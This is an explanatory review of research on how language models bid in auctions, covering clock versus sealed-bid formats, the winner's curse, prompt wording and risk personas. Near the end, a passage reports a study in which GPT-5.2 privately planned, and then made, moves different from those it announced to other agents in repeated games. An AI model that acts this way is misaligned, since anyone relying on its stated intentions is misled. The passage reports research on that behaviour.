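Errors of 0.3 or 0.5 are about as small as the clock's 50-cent steps allow. Gemini improves least. In one of its plans, it has a value of 34 but decides to leave when the price reaches 33.50, so it still shades slightly.

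The improvement could partly be because the clock figures cover only losers, who tend to have low values. Shading a low value by the same proportion takes off fewer dollars. But if GPT-4o shaded as it does in the sealed auction, counting only losers would reduce its average error from about 3.3 dollars to 2.5, which is still five times its error in the clock auction.

Shah and colleagues found the same improvement when bidders' values shared a common part. GPT-4o's SMAD was 10.7 percent with sealed bids, 0.8 percent on the open clock and 0.5 percent on the closed one. Claude's fell from 9.6 to 5.7 percent on the open clock, and Gemini's fell from 8.0 to 1.3 percent on the closed clock, but each clock figure for these two models comes from only 46 bids. Llama 3 8B produced at most eight usable bids on either clock, and these were even further from value than its sealed bids.

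In the clock auction, a bidder with a value of 30 has to agree to stay in about 60 times before it should leave. A model that left by mistake at 1 percent of the steps would drop out too early in almost half of its auctions.

The clock auction result makes it hard to argue that these models are indifferent to profit, since the same models drop out close to the right price when the decision is simpler. It doesn't quite prove that they are maximizing profit, because a bidder who only wanted to win without losing money would also stay in until the price reached their value.

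### Why staying or leaving is easier

Li's explanation is that the clock removes the need to compare cases. Suppose a bidder values the item at 40 and the price is 30. Leaving now earns her nothing, while staying until 40 earns her nothing at worst and may win her the item at a profit. At 41, winning would lose her money, so she should leave. At both prices, the worst result of the right choice is at least as good as the best result of the wrong one.

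Truthful bidding fails this test in a sealed-bid auction. The worst result of bidding 40 is to lose and make nothing, while the best result of bidding 50 is to win at a low price. To see that 40 is better, the bidder has to hold the rival bids fixed and compare the two bids case by case, as in the table above. Economists call auction rules obviously strategy-proof if the truthful strategy always passes the worst-against-best test, as it does in the clock auction.

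People also find clock auctions much easier. Li describes a 1987 experiment by Kagel, Harstad and Levin in which subjects played 30 auctions in one format or the other. The final price equaled the second-highest value in 76 percent of the clock auctions but in no more than 20 percent of the sealed-bid auctions, where prices were still far from the predicted level after 30 rounds.

*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Linchen Zhang, 2026) proposes a second reason. Suppose bids must be whole dollars, a tie means no sale and the item is worth 3.50, so the best bid is 4. Comparing 4 with 7 means checking three cases, because the results differ if the highest rival bid is 4, 5 or 6. Comparing 4 with 5 means checking only one case. If the highest rival bid is 4, a bid of 5 wins the item at a 50-cent loss. Comparing 4 with 3 also takes one case, and a series of these one-dollar comparisons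 leads to 4 from any starting bid. In a clock auction, the bidder makes one such comparison at every step, by deciding whether to leave now or one step later.

The two explanations are hard to separate because moving from a sealed bid to a clock changes both things at once. Zhang cites a 2022 experiment in which Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch had people submit a sealed bid and then watch a clock rise to that bid. People still chose only once, so the format still failed the worst-against-best test, but about half of the difference between sealed bids and the open clock disappeared. Letting people decide step by step removed another 12 percent, which was not statistically significant, and showing them when rivals left accounted for almost 40 percent. Zhang concludes that the small comparisons probably matter more than obvious strategy-proofness, but acknowledges that people may instead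 have learned from watching the clock.

Some of these possibilities can be ruled out for language models. Zhu and colleagues' clock did not show departures, and GPT-4o did no better in Shah and colleagues' study when it saw them. The models also could not learn from one auction to the next. The two simplifications remain possible explanations. A more mundane one is that bidders in a clock auction never name an amount, so a model has less occasion to apply a rule about bidding a little below value. At a price of 26.50, the same habit would mean giving up an item worth 30 and gaining nothing in return.

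### Describing a sealed bid as a clock

If presentation matters so much, describing a sealed bid as a clock might be enough to get models to bid their value. Shah and colleagues tested this by changing only the text of the second-price prompt. The new text calls the sealed bid an "automatic exit price" and explains that a simulated clock will rise from zero, removing each bidder when the price reaches its bid. The same bids produce the same winner and price as before. Unlike the human subjects, the models are never shown the clock running.

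| Model | SMAD, ordinary wording | SMAD, clock wording | Bids within 2% of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.8% | 6.2% | 28% → 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8.1% | 7.1% | 28% → 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0% | 9.3% | 62% → 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.3% | 13.5% | 6% → 22% |

The wording roughly halved the errors of GPT-4o and Gemma, but it less clearly helped Claude. Although Claude's average error fell slightly, far fewer of its bids were correct, and it went from overbidding slightly on average to underbidding fairly uniformly.

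Gemini's error nearly doubled under the clock wording. Shah and colleagues point out that Gemini was already the closest to truthful bidding, so there was little error to remove. That would explain why its bids didn't improve, but not why they got worse. Zhu and colleagues also report that clock wording strongly helped Gemma and strongly harmed Gemini, with no statistically clear effect across the four models together. The two teams share members, though, and may be describing some of the same bids. Rewordings that explain how a bid affects winning and payment, without mentioning a clock, had more consistent effects.

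Both changes have modest effects on profit. If each model shaded its bids by the same proportion at every value and its rivals bid truthfully, the clock wording would reduce GPT-4o's loss of profit from about 4 percent to 1 percent and raise Gemini's from under 1 percent to a little over 2 percent.

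## Common-value auctions: winners who lose money

The models' errors mostly made their profits smaller in private-value auctions, but bidding too high in a common-value auction often means losing money. Shah and colleagues ran common-value auctions with groups of four to seven copies of GPT-4o. In first-price auctions, the winners lost money on average at every group size, and with seven bidders no winner made a profit.

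### Why winning is bad news

*Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) illustrates the problem with two wallets. An auctioneer takes Alice's and Bob's wallets and sells them as a pair in a second-price auction in which only Alice and Bob bid. Each knows only what their own wallet holds. Suppose Alice's holds 30 dollars and Bob's is equally likely to hold any amount from 0 to 100. Bob's wallet holds 50 on average, so Alice bids 80.

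If Bob reasons the same way, Alice wins only when his wallet holds less than 30, and then it holds 15 on average. The two wallets she wins are worth about 45, and she pays Bob's bid, which averages 65. Her estimate of 80 was correct given what she knew, but she didn't consider that she would win only if Bob's wallet held less than hers. The same paper lists sales of mineral rights, book rights and baseball players' contracts in which researchers have observed this mistake.

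In the laboratory version, each bidder sees a signal, which is the item's worth plus a random error. Suppose the error is equally likely to be anything between −ε and +ε. As with the jar of coins, the highest signal tends to be too high. On average, n random errors divide the range between −ε and +ε into n + 1 equal gaps, so the largest error lies one gap below the top. This gives

average excess of the highest signal = (n − 1)/(n + 1) × ε

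A bidder should subtract this amount from her signal to estimate what the item is worth if she has the highest signal. The correction is exact if her signal is at least ε away from both the lowest and the highest possible worth.

Suppose ε is 20 and her signal is 50. With four bidders, the correction is three fifths of 20, or 12, so she should expect the item to be worth 38. With seven bidders, it is six eighths of 20, or 15, so she should expect 35. The correction is larger with seven bidders because beating six other signals usually takes a larger error than beating three.

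In a first-price auction she also needs a profit margin, which in equilibrium is about 8 with four bidders and 5 with seven. With seven bidders, the larger correction and the smaller margin offset each other, so she bids about 30, or 20 below her signal, in both cases. She can't lose money by bidding 20 below her signal, because errors never exceed 20.

### What GPT-4o wins and loses

In their prompt, Shah and colleagues call the signal a "perceived value" and describe it as a noisy measurement, with noise between −20 and +20. They tell the model that the prize has the same true value for everyone, then give the profit instruction, as in the private-value auctions. The table shows the winners' results.

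| Bidders | Average profit, first-price | Profitable wins | Average profit, second-price | Profitable wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | +1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | +0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

GPT-4o bids below its signals, but not by enough to break even. On average, with four bidders, the highest signal exceeds the prize's value by 12 and the winner overpays by 2.54, so the winning bid is about 9.5 below the highest signal. The same calculation gives a gap of 8.9 with five bidders, 8.8 with six and 9.5 with seven. The gap stays roughly the same as the number of bidders rises, but to break even it would have to grow from 12 with four bidders to 15 with seven.

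Winners do better in the second-price auctions, but not necessarily because GPT-4o corrects its estimates better there. Even if it bid the same amounts under both rules, the winner would lose less in the second-price auction, because the winner pays only the second-highest bid. With six or seven bidders, the lower price is no longer enough to prevent a statistically significant average loss.

People show the same pattern. Shah and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Kagel and Levin in which winners lost an average of $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven. The two experiments differ in details, so the direction of the change is more informative than the amounts.

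### Losing money while pursuing profit

A bidder who wants only profit can still lose money on nearly every win. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) models bidders who choose sensibly except that they ignore what their rivals' behavior reveals about the item. Such a bidder estimates the item's worth from her own signal and treats the estimate as a private value. In a second-price auction she bids the full estimate, which would be optimal if the value really were private. The paper notes that inexperienced people are more likely to bid this way.

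The earlier version of Shah and colleagues' study fits this description fairly well. Two to six bidders competed in second-price auctions for a prize worth between 20 and 79, and the models' bids matched their signals on average. If everyone bids their signal, the winner should make about 6.70 with two bidders, break even with three and lose about 8.60 with six. Shah and colleagues found that as bidders were added, the winner's median profit fell and was negative more often.

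In the current version, the prize is worth only 20 to 29, but the noise is still plus or minus 20, so every signal is too close to a boundary for the usual correction. With four bidders, the formula turns a signal of 30 into an estimate of 18, which is below the prize's minimum worth of 20. Any signal between 9 and 40 is compatible with every worth from 20 to 29, so on its own it gives no information about the prize's worth, and the best estimate remains 24.50. Only signals outside that range are informative. For example, a signal of 44 rules out any worth below 24 and raises the estimate to 26.50.

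If every bidder worked this out and bid the full estimate, ignoring only what winning reveals, winners in first-price auctions would lose about 0.57 on average with four bidders and 0.86 with seven. GPT-4o's winners lost 2.54 with four bidders and 5.55 with seven. The appendix with these results doesn't restate the range of the prize, but if the range is the same, most of the loss has a simpler cause than the winner's curse. GPT-4o seems to subtract something from its signal without checking the result against the range in the prompt. With seven bidders, the average winning bid would be about 30, which is more than the prize can be worth.

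A bidder could make either omission while trying to maximize profit. For example, a bidder who wrongly believes that the prize is worth 40 can bid 30 to try to make a profit. The losses alone can't prove that GPT-4o is trying to maximize profit, but they are weak evidence that it isn't.

Research on people also suggests that errors in estimating an item's worth matter. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) compared ordinary common-value auctions with strategically equivalent ones in which bidders were uncertain about a probability instead of a value. People overbid substantially in the first kind, but their bids in the second were consistent with equilibrium. In the experiments, the difference came from how people estimated the item's worth, not from how they bid once they had an estimate.

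Levin, Peck and Ivanov (2015) tested people's reasoning skills with tasks involving colored cards, then had them bid in a common-value Dutch auction, where the price falls until someone accepts it. A bidder about to accept can therefore see that nobody else has. Skill at updating probabilities and skill at reasoning without probabilities both helped people correct for the winner's curse, and so did watching the price fall. For people, at least, the correction depends on reasoning ability and on how the auction is presented, as well as on wanting to make money.

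### How far the models are from the benchmark

Shah and colleagues also report SMAD for common-value auctions. GPT-4o's SMAD is 60.0 percent in first-price auctions and 40.6 percent in second-price ones. GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model whose bids are almost exactly optimal when values are private, has a SMAD of 30.2 percent in first-price auctions and 14.8 percent in second-price ones. All five models deviate more in first-price auctions than in second-price ones.

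GPT-4o's first-price figure, which comes from 96 auctions at medium temperature, is probably somewhat high. SMAD was lower in the 30 auctions at low temperature (39.0 percent) and the 30 at high temperature (42.9 percent). Its second-price figures vary less, from 33.5 to 40.6 percent.

These percentages are not comparable with the private-value ones. For common values, Shah and colleagues divide the average error by the difference between the highest and lowest benchmark bids, instead of by the average benchmark bid, because bidders' values share a large component. An average error of $4 would be 20 percent of an average benchmark bid of $20, but 40 percent of a $10 difference between the highest and lowest. The paper is also inconsistent about what it measures. One appendix defines the deviation in terms of bids, while other passages describe it as based on profit and count auctions instead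 of bids.

The paper also labels two different formulas as the first-price benchmark. The first is the standard first-price result: the signal minus ε, plus a term that shrinks as the signal moves away from the lower boundary. The second sets the bid equal to the signal and is presumably meant for second-price auctions.

Correcting the label doesn't make the second formula right. In a second-price auction, a slightly higher bid only matters when the bidder is tied with her strongest rival, so she should bid what the item would be worth if they shared the highest signal. Away from the boundaries, that gives

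second-price benchmark = signal − (n − 2)/n × ε

With ε at 20, a bidder whose signal is 50 should bid 40 against three rivals and about 35.70 against six. Bidding the signal is correct only when there are two bidders. With more, a benchmark equal to the signal would give a perfect score to a bidder who ignores the winner's curse and penalize one who adjusts for it.

The first formula also fails when the prize is worth only 20 to 29. With four bidders and a signal of 20, it gives a bid of about 59. The formulas appear in an appendix about human data, where they may be used for experiments with wider ranges, so the models' scores may have been calculated differently.

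The safest comparison is therefore between models under the same auction rule. GPT-5 mini's deviation is about half of GPT-4o's in first-price auctions and just over a third in second-price ones. This suggests that reasoning training helps, but common values remain harder for GPT-5 mini than private ones. SMAD doesn't show whether GPT-5 mini's winners lost money. If the second-price benchmark was the signal, some of the model's 14.8 percent deviation could be correct shading.

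### Feedback and newer models

*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tested ChatGPT and DeepSeek in common-value auctions against simulated human bidders. At high valuations, both models bid below their valuations but still suffered from the winner's curse. At low valuations, they barely adjusted for the chance that they were underestimating the item's value. A bidder that relies too heavily on its own signal would make both mistakes.

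Feedback on past outcomes reduced the winner's curse, but GPT-4o's bids in private-value auctions didn't improve over 15 rounds. This may be because a loss is a more obvious sign of a mistake than a profit that could have been larger.

The same paper found that equilibrium bids may not be the best response to models that bid aggressively. In a second-price auction with four bidders and an error of up to 20, the equilibrium bid is 10 below the signal. If the three rivals bid their full signals, the best response is about 13.30 below it, because a signal high enough to outbid them tends to overstate the item's value by more than a winning signal does in equilibrium.

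More recent models have been tested in related settings. In *MarketBench* (2026), models bid for tasks without knowing whether they would succeed at them, so they were uncertain about their own abilities rather than about a value shared with rivals. GPT-5.2 won only 5.4 percent of its simulated auctions and earned about $0.006 per task, compared with $0.385 for a fully informed bidder. Gemini 3 Pro bid aggressively, won 84.6 percent and earned $0.303 per task, compared with $0.391 for a fully informed bidder. Neither model lost money on average.

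*Agora* (2026) describes a problem closer to the winner's curse. Its system auctions tasks to language models, and a model that overestimates its chances of success can win tasks it then gets wrong. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, the system scored 4.0 percent below a single model working alone. When the researchers calibrated the bids, bringing the models' confidence closer to their actual success rates, the system scored 2.0 percent above the single model.

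## Does changing the instructed goal change the bids?

No published experiment seems to have tested cleanly whether telling a language model to maximize profit changes its bids in a single-item auction. The closest experiments vary the attitude to risk that the model is told to adopt, or tell it that every bidder is rational. Such prompts can move the average bid by several dollars, but not always toward the optimal bid. Bids improve most when the prompt gives the model a method for finding the optimal bid or states that bid.

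### The missing comparison

In the current version of the study by Shah and colleagues, every bidder receives the profit instruction, so the results can't be used to measure how much the instruction changes the bids. With the instruction, GPT-4o has a SMAD of 27.6 percent in first-price auctions. Without it, GPT-4o might bid its full value, for a SMAD of 50 percent, which would mean the instruction nearly halves its error, or it might bid the same, which would mean the instruction has no effect.

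An experiment could isolate the effect of the instructed goal by changing only that part of the prompt and keeping the model, values and auction rules the same. One version would set no goal, one would tell the model to maximize profit, and one would intensify that instruction, perhaps by repeating it. Another would replace it with a different goal, such as winning as often as possible without losing money.

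A version with an added sentence unrelated to profit would also help, because irrelevant changes can move bids too. For the 2025 version of their study, Shah and colleagues translated the auction rules into Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Hindi. Most results changed little, but the model bid close to its full value in first-price auctions when the rules were in Russian.

The experiment would need many different values, because repeating a prompt with the same value adds little information. Zhu and colleagues found that about 40 percent of their sealed-bid plans exactly duplicated another plan by the same model for the same prompt and value.

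The choice of auction also matters. The table shows the optimal bids under five goals for a bidder with a value of 30 and two rivals. The cautious bidder would pay 4 dollars for a coin toss worth 0 or 10, and the risk-seeking one would pay 6. Their first-price bids come from the earlier formula for risk aversion, with r at about 0.76 for the cautious bidder and 1.36 for the risk-seeking one.

| Goal | First-price bid | Second-price bid |
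|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected profit | 20.00 | 30 |
| Seek profit cautiously | 21.80 | 30 |
| Seek profit while enjoying risk | 17.90 | 30 |
| Win as often as possible without losing money | 30.00 | 30 |
| Win at any price | the highest bid allowed | the highest bid allowed |

Four of the five goals lead to the same bid in a second-price auction, so even perfect bidding there would not show which of them a model was pursuing. In a first-price auction, they lead to different bids. A model that adopts the goal it is given should raise its bid from 20 to 30 when the instruction changes from maximizing profit to winning without losses. Most of the evidence, however, comes from second-price auctions.

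Researchers have varied the model's goal or the prompt's emphasis in more complicated settings, including auctions with several items and a budget. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) uses repeated auctions, with one prompt emphasizing that lower bids bring higher profits and another that higher bids win more often. Neither kind of experiment shows how a profit instruction alone changes a single bid with a known optimum.

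### The closest thing to a direct test

In the introduction to the 2025 version, Shah and colleagues report that "goal" prompting, such as reminding the model to maximize profit, brings bids closer to theory and makes auctions more efficient. An auction is efficient if the item goes to the bidder who values it most, regardless of how much profit the bidders make. If three bidders all bid 82 percent of their values in a first-price auction, the one with the highest value always wins, but each earns less than they could by bidding lower.

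Shah and colleagues come closest to testing this claim in an appendix. In their main experiments, the model bid for 15 rounds with feedback and was told to maximize the user's profit "in the long run" and to explore many strategies, including "possibly risky or aggressive options". It bid above its value 4 percent of the time in first-price auctions, 12 percent in second-price auctions and 27 percent in third-price auctions. For the appendix, they ran single-round auctions with no mention of later rounds, using the profit instruction that the current version still contains. Bids above value essentially disappeared.

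This doesn't show what a profit instruction adds, because both prompts asked for profit. The number of rounds, the feedback, the invitation to take risks and the wording of the goal all changed together. Shah and colleagues attribute the earlier high bids largely to attempts to be strategic over repeated rounds. One bidder, for example, planned to bid randomly now and then so that rivals couldn't predict its bids. They graph the single-round results but don't measure how much the error changed.

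The third-price auctions are another reason for doubt, because bidding above value is correct there, yet the model never did so in the single-round version and often bid well below its value. The new prompt and format removed high bids whether or not they were mistakes, which looks more like general caution than better profit maximization.

The instructions for the 15-round auctions also gave the model a goal besides profit. After each round, the model had to reflect on the result and was reminded that its goal was "to win the bid and make higher profits". Those aims conflict in a first-price auction, because a higher bid is more likely to win but earns less profit if it does.

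Comparing the two main studies gives another rough test, because the current version of Shah and colleagues' study includes a profit instruction and the prompts that Zhu and colleagues printed do not. With the instruction, the average error in second-price auctions is 8.7 percent of the average value for GPT-4o, 3.0 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 9.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without it, the error is at least 13 percent for GPT-4o, at least 7 percent for Gemini and about 8 percent for Claude.

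GPT-4o and Gemini therefore do better with the instruction, and Claude does slightly worse. But GPT-4o's error with the instruction rises to 14.8 percent at low temperature, so changing the temperature can make as much difference as the instruction appears to. The studies also differ in bid steps and in the length of the plans requested. The instruction may help some models modestly, or it may not help at all.

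### Profit talk without a profit instruction

The base prompt printed in Zhu and colleagues' paper describes how earnings rise and fall but doesn't contain the word "profit". Even so, in a sample of 150 baseline plans per model, 55 percent of Claude's mention a profit margin or a buffer, as do 31 percent of GPT-4o's, 29 percent of Gemini's and 13 percent of Gemma's.

A description of earnings seems to be enough to make these models write about profit. An instruction to maximize profit might then add little, because they would already assume that this is their goal. This is a guess, since a model can write about profit without giving it much weight when it bids.

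GPT-4o's second-price plans illustrate how little the stated goal determines the bid. It gave maximizing profit as its reason for three different bids. In the plan quoted earlier, it bid just below its value. In another, it bid 31 with a value of 33, to beat its rivals' likely average bid. In a third, it bid 14.50 with a value of 14, to improve its chance of winning. These examples come from a collection that includes prompts with added advice, so they may not all be replies to the base prompt.

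The models also rarely did the calculation the goal calls for. Each model computed or mentioned an expected value in only 0 to 3 percent of its baseline plans. A bidder who knows the dominant strategy doesn't need that calculation in a second-price auction, but the models mentioned a dominant strategy in hardly any of their plans either.

### Giving models an attitude to risk

Zhu and colleagues instructed models to adopt personas with different attitudes to risk. Besides the risk-averse persona described earlier, they tested a risk-neutral one, which would pay 5 dollars for the same coin toss, and a risk-seeking one, which would pay 6. The auctions were second-price, so all three should have bid their value.

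The table gives the results in dollars across four models. A negative average error means that bids were below value on average. The q-value measures statistical significance, adjusted for the number of prompts tested, and values below 0.05 count as significant.

| Persona | Average error | Average distance from value | q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.67 | 3.20 | |
| Risk averse | −4.71 | 4.71 | 0.027 |
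| Risk neutral | −1.82 | 2.57 | 0.23 |
| Risk seeking | +8.40 (Claude only) | 3.49 | 0.93 |

All four models bid worse when given the risk-averse persona. The average signed error of these bids is the same size as their average distance from value, so almost none of them can have been above value.

The risk-seeking persona had its most dramatic effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose average bid went from 0.49 below value to 8.40 above.

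If Claude has a value of 30 and bids 38.40 against two rivals who bid their values, it wins an extra 24 percent of auctions, at an average loss of 4.37 in each. This cuts its average profit by 28 percent, from 3.75 to 2.70. Bidding 4.71 too low would cut its profit by about 7 percent, and bidding 2.67 too low would cut it by about 2 percent.

The other three models probably bid better as risk seekers. If each model contributed about the same number of bids, Claude's error accounts for at least 2.10 of the overall average distance of 3.49. That leaves an average distance of no more than about 1.90 for GPT-4o, Gemini and Gemma, compared with at least 3.40 under the base prompt. These models normally bid too low, so the risk-seeking persona happened to bring them closer to their values by raising their bids. It also raised Claude's bids, which were already close to its values, far above them.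 A persona that changes bids without changing how a model works them out will help or hurt depending on what the model would have bid without it.

The risk-neutral persona is most like a profit instruction, because someone who maximizes expected profit is by definition risk neutral. It reduced the average distance between bids and value by a fifth, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

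In the 2025 version of their study, Shah and colleagues also explained risk neutrality to the model and encouraged it to adopt that attitude. Bids above value nearly disappeared, but the squared error from bids below value rose by 14 percent, and the bids fit the benchmark slightly worse overall. The prompt already included a profit instruction, so the extra text may have had less to add. Together, the two results give no good reason to expect that restating the goal in terms of risk would help much.

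### Telling models that everyone is rational

In another prompt, Zhu and colleagues come close to instructing the model to maximize profit. They tell it that every bidder "is rational and maximizes their own earnings", that every bidder knows this about the others, and so on indefinitely, which economists call common knowledge of rationality. They then ask for the optimal strategy and whether all rational bidders would converge on one.

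The average distance from value fell from 3.16 to 2.13 dollars, or by about a third. This doesn't clearly show that stating the goal works, because the prompt does more than imply that the model, as one of the bidders, maximizes its earnings. It also hints that a single correct strategy exists and instructs the model to find it. The base prompt for this comparison already mentioned rational agents, so it wasn't entirely neutral either.

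A related prompt suggests that mentioning earnings maximization is not what helped. It tells the model that its rivals want to maximize their earnings, then asks how they will behave and whether this affects what the model should do. With this prompt, all four models bid further from their values, and the average distance rose from 3.16 to 3.93. The prompts differ both in whose goal they describe and in what they ask. Still, asking about rivals directs the model towards something irrelevant in a second-price auction instead of towards the optimal strategy. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest that the common-knowledge prompt worked because it states a conclusion instead of asking for a forecast.

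These results are reasonable evidence about the four models tested, but weak evidence about language models in general. Zhu and colleagues describe the persona and belief comparisons as exploratory, and they corrected for having tested 20 prompts. After the correction, the improvement from the common-knowledge prompt and the harm from the risk-averse persona both have q-values of 0.027. Neither effect is significant in a stricter check that treats the four models as the independent units. That check is hard to pass with so few models, because even if a prompt had no effect, all four would shift in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Each model was also run only once with each prompt.

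### The same goal with different methods

The 2025 version of the study by Shah and colleagues includes something like the reverse of the missing experiment. They kept the profit instruction and changed the help given with it, in second-price auctions with values up to $99. The table shows how well bids matched values, measured by R², which is 1 if every bid equals the bidder's value and can be negative if bids are far off.

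| Text added to the prompt or changed in it | R² |
|---|---|
| None | 0.48 |
| Rules reworded as a "price to win" set by the rivals | 0.53 |
| Rules reworded as a rising clock | 0.30 |
| Encouragement to be risk neutral | 0.40 |
| Steps for checking a bid against higher and lower ones | 0.84 |
| Correct advice to bid one's value | 0.95 |
| Wrong advice to bid half one's value | −0.83 |

The row about checking a bid is the most informative. That prompt contains instructions to choose a possible bid, then think through what would happen with a lower or higher one. It doesn't include the answer or a stronger request for profit, yet it removes most of the error. The model could evidently bid much better for the same goal once it had a procedure to follow.

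When Shah and colleagues asked for bids directly, without letting the model write a plan or reflect on earlier rounds, it bid almost the same amounts in first-price and second-price auctions. The right bid in the first-price auction is two thirds of the right bid in the second-price auction. The model presumably still had the profit instruction, since they describe it as common to all their experiments.

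The wrong advice conflicted with the instructed goal. The prompt attributes the advice to economists but asks the model to consider whether they might be right. Many bidders began by bidding half their value. Some raised their bids in later rounds, but they never reached the optimum.

Feedback may have made the bad advice hard to detect, because the rivals were following it too. With values up to 49, a bidder with a value of 30 would make 7.50 on average if all three bid half their values, compared with 3.75 if all three bid their full values, so the advice would seem to work. The bidder would make about 13.70 by bidding 30 against rivals who still halved theirs, but it would have to work that out for itself.

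## What models say about their strategy and what they bid

Models usually bid the amount they have just written in their plan, so most of the error is already in the plan. But the plan is a poor guide to whether the model understands the auction. The two rewordings that improve bids most don't lead models to write more about why the better bid is right, and several prompts that add a lot of strategic language to the plans don't measurably improve the bids.

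### Scoring the plans

Zhu and colleagues saved 21,990 plans that the models wrote before acting, including 14,073 from sealed second-price auctions. The prompt set a limit of 50 words, but the median plan has 68.

Zhu and colleagues wrote 18 keyword rules to classify the plans. One rule detects an intention to bid below value, for example, and another detects a correct statement that the winner pays the second-highest bid. Others detect guesses about rivals or words such as "overpay". A program then sorted each plan into one of ten types based on which rules matched it. The researchers finalized the rules before they analyzed the rewordings, so they couldn't adjust the rules to suit the results.

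Keyword rules miss anything a model phrases in an unexpected way. An early set used phrases from auction theory, such as "no risk" and "can't lose", but almost no plan contained them, so Zhu and colleagues rewrote part of it using words the models use. The rules also ignore negation, so a plan that rejects shading can count as a plan to shade. This rarely matters here because the four models almost never mention shading to reject it.

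As a check, Zhu and colleagues had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sort 2,573 of the plans without seeing the bids, the values or the keyword results. When they merged the types into broader groups, this judge agreed with the keyword rules on 64 percent of plans. Some of that agreement is luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa removes it:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

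Chance would produce about 20 percent agreement here, so kappa is 0.44 ÷ 0.80, or 0.55. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the full ten types, kappa is only 0.36.

A kappa of 0.55 is high enough to estimate roughly what share of plans gets each label, but too low to trust the label on any one plan. The language model and the keyword list could also both mislabel the same plan, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right. Zhu and colleagues had a procedure for people to label about 100 plans by hand, but had not yet used it.

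### Choosing a bad plan or failing to carry one out

A model can bid badly because it follows a bad plan or because it departs from a good one. The bids may look equally wrong, but better plans won't help a model that doesn't follow them.

Language models sometimes don't act on their own correct reasoning. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 27B, an older Google model, a set of buttons with different random payouts and told it to maximize its total reward over 50 presses. They had it score each button with a standard formula that adds a bonus for rarely tried buttons to the average payout so far. The model correctly identified the highest-scoring button in 87 percent of its written calculations. But when the calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21 percent of the time, and 58 percent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons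 it had already tried.

*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) describes a similar failure in a game where the player builds walls to trap a cat. Before one game, the model had stored a long strategy text that included sound advice about closing gaps between walls, but it didn't act on the advice until the cat was close to escaping.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the models' bids mostly match their written plans. Depending on the model, 80 to 93 percent of plans contain a dollar amount, and the correlation between that amount and the bid is 0.97 to 0.99. The correlation slightly overstates the match because both numbers rise with the bidder's value. The average gap between the stated amount and the bid is more informative, and the table compares it with the average gap between bid and value across all the sealed second-price plans.

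| Model | Gap between planned and actual bid | Distance between bid and value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | $0.28 | $5.53 |
| GPT-4o | $0.28 | $3.01 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.40 | $1.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.82 | $2.27 |

For Gemma and GPT-4o, the gap between the planned bid and the actual bid is less than a tenth of the error, so nearly all of the error must already be in the plan. The evidence for this is weaker for Claude, whose gap is more than a third of its error. Some of Claude's gap may not be real, because the program that extracts the planned bid may pick the wrong number when the text contains several.

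The models' stated intentions match their bids too.

| Intention in the plan | Plans | What the models bid | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid below value | 7,469 | 97% below value | −$1.84 |
| Bid above value | 1,797 | 88% above value | +$1.88 |
| Bid exactly value | 950 | 78% within 50 cents of value | $1.03 in either direction |
| None of these | 4,541 | mostly too low | −$4.84 |

The counts for each intention add up to more than the total of 14,073 plans because some plans match more than one intention. In only about 210 plans, or 1.5 percent of the total, a model planned to bid exactly its value but then bid more than 50 cents away from it. These are the clearest cases of a good plan badly carried out. The models' main problem is that they seldom plan to bid their value.

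Plans and bids probably match so well because the plan usually contains the bid and nothing happens between the two. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in games with steps between the plan and the move. Groups of five models played repeated games in which each model wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, read their announcements and then moved. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, GPT-5.2 made a different move from the one it had announced 97 percent of the time, and in more than 90 percent of those cases its private plan already included the move it made.

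In another game, one player has to volunteer to accept a lower payoff or everybody loses. When GPT-5.2 broke its announcement in this game, it had planned to do so only 4.5 percent of the time. It had read the other players' announcements by the time it acted, and may have been reacting to them. A bidder in a sealed auction learns nothing new between planning and bidding, so the close match between plans and bids in sealed auctions may not carry over to auctions with several rounds.

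### The main kinds of plan

The most common plan in second-price auctions is to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin, which would make sense if the winner paid its own bid. It accounts for 63 percent of Gemini's plans, 38 percent of GPT-4o's, 37 percent of Claude's and 2 percent of Gemma's.

A closely related plan is to bid low to avoid paying too much. With a value of 44, Gemini bids 43.90 "to avoid overbidding and risking a loss". A bid of 44 couldn't have lost it money either, because the winner never pays more than its own bid. Bidding low for this reason is the most common type of plan for Gemma, at 38 percent, and the second most common for GPT-4o, at 28 percent. The judge put most of these plans under other types, so counting them together with the profit-margin plans is safer.

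Some plans start from a guess about rivals. The GPT-4o plan mentioned earlier, which led to a bid of 31 on a value of 33, includes the line "Assume others bid around $25–$30". Even if that guess is right, a bid of 33 would win the same item at the same price.

Other plans raise the bid to win more often. This is the main idea in 30 percent of Claude's plans, which helps explain why Claude sometimes bids too high and sometimes too low.

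The largest errors come from the 4,541 plans in which the keyword rules detect no intention to bid below, at or above value. Bids after these plans average 4.84 dollars below value. At least one of these plans does contain a rule based on value, though it is a bad rule that the keywords don't cover. Zhu and colleagues describe the plans as having no such rule, but in their own example Gemini has a value of 17, writes "A good starting point is half my value" and bids 8.50.

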